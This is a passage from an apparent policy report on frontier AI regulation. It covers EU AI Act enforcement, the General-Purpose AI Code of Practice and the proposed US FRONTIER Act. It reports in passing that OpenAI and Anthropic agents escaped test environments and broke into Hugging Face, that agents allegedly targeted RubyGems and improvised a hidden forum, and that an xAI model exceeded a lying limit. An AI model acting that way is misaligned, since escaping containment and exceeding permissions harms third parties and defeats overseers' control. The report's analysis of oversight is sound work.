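The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but models on the market by then generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, so that model does not qualify for the extra two years.

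### How the Code of Practice turns duties into practice

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on July 10, 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk, and it makes the Article 55 duties much more specific. For example, a developer must state which attackers it intends to stop, including its own insiders and outside groups that don't work for a government. The Code also replaces "without undue delay" with incident reporting deadlines that depend on the harm. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The theft of a model's weights counts as such a breach even if nobody is hurt, unlike under the US state laws.

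The fourth of the chapter's ten commitments concerns whether a risk is acceptable. A developer that signs must consider at least four risks: loss of control, cyber offense, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it sets tiers based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond the model's current abilities.

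Suppose a developer is assessing a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. It decides that a model reaches its top tier if it can complete half of a set of expert hacking tasks without help, and that it will not release such a model without much stricter safeguards. The new model completes 44% of the tasks. The Code also requires a safety margin for uncertainty in the test and for changes after release, so the developer can't conclude from this score alone that the model is below the tier. If users raised the scores of its earlier models by ten points with better prompts, the developer would struggle to justify a margin of five points. With a margin of ten, it would have to treat the model as having reached the top tier.

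The developer in this example chooses the tasks, the 50% line, the safeguards and the margin. It must justify in its safety framework how these choices keep the risk acceptable, and explain in a report to the AI Office why this model passes. If the model fails, the developer has to add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model, and assess it again before going ahead.

The Code doesn't set a maximum level of risk, so another developer could set its threshold at 80% and offer a justification for that too. But the AI Office can ask for the reasoning and reject it. A required margin for uncertainty would also make it harder for a developer to treat a lack of evidence as a reason to skip safeguards, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex.

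The Code also explains some features of the *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI uses in California. The framework uses the Code's four risk categories. OpenAI's promise to update its reports only for models subject to the AI Act makes sense legally, because the Code requires such updates and SB 53 doesn't. It is harder to explain why the framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, since the Code appears to require tiers for all four risks.

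### What signing changes

Just before enforcement began, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reported that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. A signatory can rely on the Code to show that it meets its legal duties. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties but must, under *Article 55*, "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance." According to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026), the Commission has said that it will trust signatories more and send non-signatories more requests for information. The Commission must also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine.

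Signing the Code gives less protection than following an official technical standard, because it creates no legal presumption of compliance. The AI Office can still find that a signatory has breached the Act. But breaking a commitment in the Code is not itself an offense, unlike breaking a published framework in California. A company that does so loses its easiest way to prove that it complies with the Act and has to find another.

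Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers, went far beyond the Act and would hold back frontier AI in Europe. Whether the Code goes far beyond the Act is hard to assess, because the Act is so general that almost any specific reading adds something to it. For example, the Act contains no five-day deadline, but Meta still has to report a serious incident without undue delay and might struggle to argue that three weeks was acceptable. Because it didn't sign, Meta is freer to choose its own methods but has to defend each one.

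Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which it supported. It said other parts of the code would seriously harm innovation and called the copyright provisions an overreach. It must therefore show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. Signing did not guarantee cautious conduct on safety, since about a month later xAI released the coding model that exceeded the company's own limit on lying.

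### From compliance talks to fines

For the first year, developers had duties but the Commission couldn't penalize them. The AI Office used the time to hold what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff and a developer discuss how the developer assesses and reduces risk. The European Commission describes these talks on its AI Act help page as "a first tool of choice" and says that they will continue, and perhaps intensify, now that the office has formal powers. The approach is a form of graduated enforcement, with these steps:

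| Step | Legal basis | What the AI Office or Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance dialogue | Informal | Ask questions and suggest improvements |
| Information request | Article 91 | Require documents, test results and explanations |
| Model evaluation | Article 92 | Obtain access to the model, including source code, and appoint independent experts to test it |
| Ordered measures | Article 93 | Require compliance or specific safeguards; in serious cases, restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
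| Fine | Article 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can evaluate a model if the information it has received is insufficient, or if the scientific panel warns it of a systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes the procedural rules, which took effect on August 10, 2026. These rules cover how a developer gives access to its model, how the Commission selects outside experts, and how a company responds to preliminary findings before any fine.

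Regulators could order quite narrow measures. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggests that they could restrict a model's internet access until its developer fixes a safety problem. Ordering a model's withdrawal is more drastic, but Pandit points out that the developer can shut down that model and switch to another. An order to leave the EU market also wouldn't necessarily stop the developer from testing the same model in San Francisco.

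A company can also offer commitments during a formal dialogue. If the Commission accepts them, it can make them legally binding and close the matter without ordering anything else. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by agreeing to change their behavior. An AI developer might commit to have an outside team check that a test environment is sealed before each cyberattack test. The AI Office could then enforce that specific promise without having to prove that the developer's general approach to risk was inadequate.

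Because the maximum fine is whichever figure is higher, any company with turnover below €500 million could be fined up to €15 million, even a startup with little revenue. California's SB 53 penalty would not apply to such a startup. For the largest companies, the percentage of turnover is the higher figure, and Christoph calculates that Alphabet, Google's parent, could be fined more than €9 billion.

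Under Article 101, general-purpose model developers that ignore an information request face a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, the figure given in the legal analysis on Mondaq. Christoph puts the maximum at 1%, but that limit belongs to a separate provision on AI systems.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers before the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, confirmed the requests on August 26 in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. She posted about them on LinkedIn over the weekend of August 29, and the Commission told the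 press on September 1 that there were more than 30 recipients, according to Boursorama (2026). Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, which can't be right if Virkkunen was discussing them on August 26.

One set of requests, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen said the Commission had chosen companies that hadn't published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. The other set, about safety, went to some developers of the most advanced models. The Commission asked them how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission hadn't sent the safety request to every developer because it had already been talking closely with some of them.

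Mätzler reports that the document was titled "Simple request for information." Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding. Euractiv adds that a company that doesn't answer receives a second request and risks a fine only if it ignores that one too. The word "simple" suggests that Euractiv's account better describes what happened in August. A false or misleading answer is riskier than no answer because it can itself lead to a fine.

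The Commission did not name the recipients at first. On October 9, *persoenlich.com* carried a German news agency report, *KI-Angriffe*, in which Virkkunen said that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received requests. By then the main subject was the summer's intrusions. The AI Office had judged that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. It isn't clear whether either company also received a request in August.

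The Commission then asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. OpenAI and Anthropic had each received two requests, and the Commission had their replies by November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

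The Commission is planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, published on December 4. They said proceedings could begin in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, which was still its position on December 6, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Opening proceedings would not mean that either company had broken the law.

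### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic may depend on whether the Act applies during internal testing. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act exempts research in two places. Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and Article 2(8) excludes such work from the Act's scope.

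Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, calls the Act "product legislation," built around the moment when a company puts a product on the market. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, quotes Gori as saying that applying the AI Office's powers to unreleased models raises complex questions of interpretation. Four members of the European Parliament go further, saying the current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase," as The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* reports. But one of the four, Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator on the Act, has also said that the AI Office has the legal powers it needs. The four want the EU to revive its shelved rules on liability for harm caused by AI.

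The Commission told Soares that the duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model," beginning with its main training run. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, says the law applies from the testing phase if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's internal market. Article 55 gives the Commission's position some support, because it requires companies to address systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. The word "development" would add very little if the duty began only at release.

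An exemption for work done before a model reaches the market may cover one model in an incident but not another. OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI had previewed GPT-5.6 in June, so if customers in the EU could already use Sol when the test went wrong in July, the exemption would not obviously cover it. OpenAI would have a much stronger case for exempting the prototype. The Commission might still object if the prototype came from the same initial training run as a released model, because its guidelines treat a company's later development of a model as part of that model's life. OpenAI hasn't said publicly whether the prototype came from such a run.

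The location of the victims could matter too. Regnier's version of the rule requires an effect on the EU's internal market, and Hugging Face is an American company with European users. That is probably why the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether the breaches affected any organizations based in the EU.

Timing is another difficulty, since the intrusion into Hugging Face took place before the Commission could impose fines. OpenAI had legal duties in July 2026, but it could argue that breaching them did not yet carry a penalty. The Commission would have a simpler case if it found that OpenAI's risk assessment was still inadequate after August 2. The people who spoke to Bloomberg described a similar theory, in which the violation would be a failure to assess risk during internal research.

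The reporting duty raises similar questions, but the EU has already learned more from it than California did from SB 53. Both companies told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to an official quoted in The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI also formally reported the Hugging Face intrusion under the AI Act. Its report isn't an admission that the Act covers internal tests, since a cautious company might report an incident it believes is exempt, and the Commission says that reporting does not concede wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

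OpenAI did not file a report on an earlier incident. Independent security researchers revealed in September that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May, and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum.

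Soares describes the RubyGems report as legally required. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* is more careful. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had sent no formal report, but the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. The incident would be hard to call serious if the agents only collected public information, but an attempted break-in could well qualify. A developer that investigates such an allegation half-heartedly may therefore never become obliged to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable but that future incidents may not be. The Commission could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples, including some near misses, without waiting for a court ruling.

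### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

Another part of the AI Act covers high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who gets a job or a loan, and it binds many deployers. A bank that uses AI to judge whether applicants can repay a loan, for example, will have to follow the supplier's instructions, have trained staff oversee the system, and assess its effects on people's fundamental rights before using it. These rules were due to apply from August 2026.

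In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because the technical standards that companies would use to comply weren't ready. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. The original proposal tied the start date to the readiness of the standards. The final law, the AI Omnibus, sets fixed dates instead, so the EU could face the same problem again if the standards are late.

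There was a reasonable case for the delay. The law's requirements for high-risk systems include accuracy and robustness, but without a standard the bank's supplier would have to guess how accurate a credit model must be. A large supplier could pay lawyers and engineers to make a defensible guess, while a small one might leave the market or ignore the rule. But the delay also means that a person who is wrongly refused a loan waits 16 months longer for these protections, although data protection and discrimination law still apply. The Commission is using some of the time to prepare deployers. Uuk reports that the Commission has published a draft template for the fundamental rights assessment, open for comment until January 15, 2027.

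For frontier models, by contrast, the EU didn't wait for formal standards. Experts finished the Code of Practice in about ten months. The Code leaves developers to set their own tiers and margins, but it allowed the duties to start on time. A legislature that depends on standard-setting bodies might want a temporary code ready in case those bodies miss their deadline.

The AI Omnibus expanded the AI Office's responsibilities without delaying its powers over general-purpose models. The office now supervises AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, which would include ChatGPT, and systems built into very large online platforms.

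### Pace, staffing and the case for dialogue

The AI Office has not been especially slow. It sent its first requests 22 days after gaining the power to do so, and proceedings in December or January would come within about six months. The Commission moved at a similar pace under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. The rules for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023, and the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. However, it didn't issue its first fine, €120 million against X, until December 2025. If a case against OpenAI took as long, the decision would come around the end of 2028.

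Staffing is a more serious concern. A Commission official told Soares in July that the AI Office had 145 people in six teams, including 38 in safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The New Indian Express put the total at around 125 in October. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described an expansion by 38 people, but Soares reports that these posts were only proposed and depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

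These numbers are large compared with those of New York's new office, but the AI Office has dozens of companies to supervise. A safety team of 38 could probably do only a few investigations a year as deep as METR's 11-week study of Anthropic. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit, argues that the office should therefore concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models.

The staff shortage is also part of the case for dialogue. If an AI Office engineer notices that a developer's test environment has a route to the internet, a call could get it closed the same day, while a formal order might take months. Talks also let officials learn from people who understand the models better than they do. Companies may share more if they don't expect every admission to lead to a fine. OpenAI's and Anthropic's early warnings to the Commission are some evidence for this, although both companies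 also had a legal duty to report serious incidents.

But outsiders can't tell how well the talks work. The AI Office had been holding them for almost a year when OpenAI's models escaped, and it hasn't said whether it had asked OpenAI before then how the company isolated models during tests. Regnier says the rules have already forced companies to hand over information, but declined to give details. The office could publish general lessons from its talks, such as which kinds of safety margin it has found too small, without naming a company or revealing a security weakness.

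Talks also depend on the threat of tougher enforcement, and politics may weaken that threat. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law for digital markets. An EU official told The New Indian Express that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American developers because Europe depends on their technology. But the Commission has repeatedly fined large American companies under other laws despite the same pressure, so OpenAI and Anthropic would be unwise to assume that it won't do so again.

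The AI Office may be weakest at checking what companies say. Uuk summarizes an open letter in which campaigners, researchers and two members of the European Parliament note that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computation and test results independently. Article 92 lets the office test a model, but doesn't guarantee access. It took the EU months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US government issued export control orders, and an official conceded that this could happen again. A developer may already be testing a more capable model by the time the office can test the current one.

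## The FRONTIER Act proposal: privately run, publicly licensed verification

The EU relies on an understaffed public office to judge whether developers have reduced their risks enough. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill numbered H.R. 9925, would give much of this work to private organizations that the government licenses. It would also displace much of the frontier safety law in California, New York and Illinois. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Congress has not passed it, and Trahan is already rewriting it.

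The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from early June that covered topics from teacher training to cybersecurity. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so its drafters split it up and made the rules for frontier developers a separate bill.

### Three tiers of developer

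Each tier has its own duties and also those of the tiers above it in this table.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun training, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | One with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use |
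| Very large frontier developer | One with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

The middle tier would catch many of the well-funded startups that the state laws miss. But both upper tiers have a revenue test, so a company that spent $30 billion on AI but sold very little would never need a verifier. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Raising them would help if ordinary models came to exceed 10^26 operations, but not if better training methods produced dangerous models with less computation.

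The annual audit would be a compliance check like Illinois's. The Under Secretary would also have 180 days to set minimum requirements for frameworks, and could require developers to state the test score at which they will treat a model as dangerous.

The bill also drops the injury condition that exempted the Hugging Face intrusion from reporting under SB 53. A developer would have to report any unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of a frontier model. OpenAI would probably have had to report the intrusion within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The bill doesn't define "loss of control," so a developer could still dispute whether minor cases count.

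Most violations carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day counts as a new violation. In the earlier example of skipped security work, the violation would have to last more than 400 days before the expected penalty exceeded the gain. Injunctions may be more useful than penalties. The US Attorney General, and state attorneys general who opt in, could ask a court to order compliance.

### What the verifier does

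The bill calls the verifiers independent verification organizations. An applicant for a license must submit a plan that describes its tests, its staff and how it will keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary can license an applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate.

A very large developer must then give its verifier access to unredacted records, systems and staff. The verifier reports at least every six months and sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to bargain over the conclusions first. The developer has 14 days to describe its response to any recommendations, and the verifier has another seven days to say whether that response is adequate. The developer must pass this opinion on to the Under Secretary. If the verifier concludes that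 new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, it must issue a supplemental report within seven days.

However, nothing in the bill directly requires the developer to fix what the verifier finds. The government could penalize a developer for refusing access or failing to respond, but not for having inadequate precautions. A developer could apparently answer that it disagrees and intends to do nothing. The public would see a redacted copy of the verifier's report, which might embarrass the company into changing its mind. The Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action." These might add the missing requirement, but it is unclear whether they would bind developers or only verifiers.

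Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that says it developed and championed this model of verification, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent."

### Emergency orders

The government's strongest power applies to imminent catastrophic risks. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, and can also do this without a referral.

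If the Secretary serves a provisional order on March 1, the developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing. If it asks on March 11, the Secretary must decide by April 10. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, on April 15, unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one. A final order issued on April 14 would last 90 days, until July 13. The Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal would require a new finding based on the facts at that point.

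Until there is a final order, courts can review the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose six weeks of work on a model without going before a judge. The Secretary who issued the order, or someone the Secretary chose, would hear its objections. The restriction is meant to let the government act quickly, since a lawsuit could otherwise keep a dangerous model running. A developer that breaks an order risks a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who does so willfully risks up to ten years in prison.

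It isn't clear how close a disaster has to be before the Secretary can stop a model. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk," and it defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Read literally, this would let the Secretary, a single political appointee, stop any model that carries such a risk today, even if the harm might come years from now. That could include almost any frontier model that worries experts. A developer would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent." That narrower reading would leave the government with little power over a developer with weak precautions until it is nearly too late.

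The bill makes these orders the only way for anyone in the federal government, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. That protects companies from improvised bans, but if the Secretary refused to act, no other federal official could restrict a model on this ground.

### How two honest verifiers can disagree

Verifiers have to judge whether a developer's precautions are "adequate to ensure that the anticipated benefits of a frontier model" outweigh its catastrophic risk. They must consider both probability and magnitude. In its simplest form, a model passes when

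B > p × L

where B is the expected benefit, p is the probability of a catastrophe with the safeguards in place, and L is the loss it would cause.

Two verifiers assessing the same model might agree that it will bring $20 billion in benefits over the next year and that the worst plausible outcome, an engineered pandemic, would cost $10 trillion.

| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated probability of the pandemic in that year | 0.1% | 0.5% |
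| Expected loss | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected benefit | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Verdict | Adequate | Inadequate |

The verdict changes at a probability of 0.2%. Neither verifier can measure the probability directly, so each multiplies estimates of how likely it is that someone gets past the safeguards, that the model then supplies crucial help, and that the attack succeeds. If B's estimate is about 1.7 times A's at each of these three steps, its final figure is five times as high. It would take a very long time to learn from experience which verifier is right, because the chance of a century passing without such a pandemic would be about 90% if A were right and still about 61% if B were.

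Even with better estimates, the benchmark would also let developers leave more danger in place the more useful their models are, although many of the people exposed to the danger may get little of the benefit. Suppose the model's expected benefit were $200 billion, so that it passed even on B's figures. A $1 billion safeguard that halved the risk would save an expected $25 billion in that year, but the benchmark wouldn't require it, because the benefits already outweigh the risk. A duty to take reasonable care, like the one in SB 1047, probably would require it.

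A benchmark of this kind is still better than a requirement for "appropriate" safeguards, because it describes a result that verifiers can debate using numbers. The Under Secretary must also set minimum requirements for assessments, and could require every verifier to use the same loss figures and the cautious end of its own range of probabilities. The two verdicts would then differ less often, but the government would be making more of the difficult judgments that it was supposed to leave to licensed verifiers.

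### The case for a market in regulation

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out the underlying idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023), building on their 2019 paper. Government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators to deliver it. Each company must buy the services of one of these regulators. The regulators compete to find better and cheaper methods, while government monitors their results and withdraws licenses from those that fall short.

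The FRONTIER Act is a weaker form of private regulation, since its verifiers recommend measures to their clients instead of imposing them. Their results would also be especially hard to measure. A government could check a private regulator of self-driving cars by counting crashes, but if no AI catastrophes occur, a lax verifier's record will look the same as a strict one's.

The main argument for the bill is that testing methods can improve without new legislation. If researchers discovered that models behave better when they recognize a test, a verifier could redesign its tests within weeks, while Congress might need years to amend a statute that prescribed the old tests. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the bill for this flexibility. The bill requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's license if technology has made its methods obsolete.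 Private organizations can also offer higher salaries than governments usually do.

Fathom goes further and argues that competition between verifiers will make the system work. It has a stake in that conclusion because it promoted this model to policymakers around the country. Experience in other industries is much less encouraging.

### Shopping for a lenient verifier

The developer chooses its verifier and presumably pays the fee. In the example above, it would have good reason to hire Verifier A, and Verifier B would have to relax its methods or lose the work. Even if ten honest verifiers made estimates scattered around the true risk, the developer could hire the most optimistic one, and that verifier's estimate would usually be too low.

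Credit-rating agencies had the same business model before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated those securities, and US regulators relied on the ratings to decide which investments were safe enough for many institutions. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were eventually downgraded. Leniency was only part of the cause. The agencies' models also underestimated how many borrowers would default together if house prices fell nationwide, a mistake that an agency with no conflict of interest could have made.

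Older evidence better isolates the effect of who pays for ratings. In the early 1970s Moody's charged the companies whose bonds it rated, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie found that Moody's rated the same bonds higher, on average, than Standard & Poor's did. After Standard & Poor's switched to charging companies in 1974, its ratings rose and the gap closed. Competition didn't improve ratings either. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, its rivals' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting default.

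An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors report more accurately when the firms they audit don't choose or pay them and their work is checked. Factories there chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan arranged for some factories to get a randomly assigned auditor instead, paid from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

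The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" a verifier's findings, which is similar to a repeat measurement. This is probably the bill's best protection against leniency, especially if the Under Secretary used a different verifier and chose some cases at random. Verifiers would also have to disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, would report every year on their independence.

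A verifier would lose its license if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate precautions, unless it could show that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a good reason to document the problems they find. But enforcement would require someone in government to recognize that the precautions were inadequate, ideally before a disaster occurs. If only two verifiers had licenses, the Under Secretary might also hesitate to revoke one and leave half the industry without a verifier.

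The bill lacks Gujarat's other two safeguards, which are assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common fund. It also doesn't stop a developer from replacing a strict verifier after a bad report. For annual auditors, it bans fees that depend on the result, but it leaves the equivalent rule for verifiers to the Under Secretary. Because there are only a handful of very large developers, a verifier might earn most of its income from one of them while having to show that it is independent of the industry.

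Verifiers would also be almost immune from lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury that resulted from willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations would take the job, because one disaster could bankrupt them. But a limit on damages would have provided much of that protection while still letting victims sue careless verifiers, who would otherwise risk only losing their license.

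Verification might also start late. Very large developers get a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take clients. If no applicant qualifies, developers never have to hire a verifier.

### Pre-emption and the rewrite

Pre-emption, the displacement of state law by federal law, has been the most contentious part of federal AI policy. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that a December 2025 executive order from the Trump administration created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and that in July 2026 the administration's Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override some of them.

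The FRONTIER Act is narrower than the moratorium. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still regulate deployers, protect minors and enforce general laws that don't single out AI developers, so California's unfair competition and nuisance claims against OpenAI could probably continue.

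A state might argue that the word "new" protects laws already in force on the day the bill passes. The sponsors' summary suggests otherwise, as does the bill's ban on enforcing, as well as adopting, the laws it covers. If the sponsors are right, pre-emption would begin without delay, but large developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and hire an auditor. During that year, a developer might not have to follow a framework under either state or federal law.

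The June draft would have blocked a broader group of state laws, but only for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). H.R. 9925 has no time limit. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator, objected to a three-year ban at a December 1 panel because "three years is a lifetime in AI." His objection applies more strongly to a permanent ban.

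Industry wants a single set of rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites an estimate by the trade group's chief economist that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue expected from faster adoption of AI. The estimate is of little use for judging this bill because the bill would leave most state AI laws in place. The three frontier safety laws it targets are already very similar and apply to few companies.

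Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, rates the bill above the June draft in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, but objects to the pre-emption clause and the lack of any route for whistleblowers. The June draft did include whistleblower protections, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under H.R. 9925, an employee could report an incident through a confidential channel open to the public, but nothing in the bill would stop the company from firing that employee. California's protections might survive pre-emption, since whistleblowing isn't clearly part of any of the three areas.

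On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a new version with "floor" pre-emption. The federal law would override weaker state laws but let states keep more protective ones. A 72-hour federal deadline for incident reports would presumably replace California's 15-day deadline, while a state ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models would survive. The rule would be harder to apply to a state law that required less frequent assessments than the federal one but made their recommendations binding. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or clause by clause.

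The new version would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI that helps build its successors, according to a Politico report summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December. As of early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to committee. Unless Congress passes the bill before the session ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both houses, which favors Trahan's version, but President Trump could veto it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)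 predicts pressure for frontier safety legislation but describes its scope and timing as uncertain.

### Rival proposals

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the government to set safety standards itself, and Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner have proposed a federal AI Safety Board. A single public body could settle the dispute between Verifiers A and B by choosing one method for everyone, and developers couldn't shop around for a more lenient one. But if it chose badly, the mistake would affect every developer. It would also need a large expert staff, which neither California nor the EU has found easy to assemble.

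The White House has preferred voluntary arrangements, including an accord in September 2026. A developer that breaks a voluntary commitment hasn't broken a federal safety law, though a state may treat a broken public promise as an unfair business practice, as California does in its suit against OpenAI.

Participation is also voluntary under Trump's executive order of June 2. The order told agencies to create a framework through which developers can give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. It expressly rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Early access therefore differs from drug approval, to which an official likened it, because a drug company can't sell a new drug until regulators approve it.

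The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, comes closer to the comparison. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine a model for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and would generally have to carry out its recommendations. If the agency missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This prevents endless delay but also means an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

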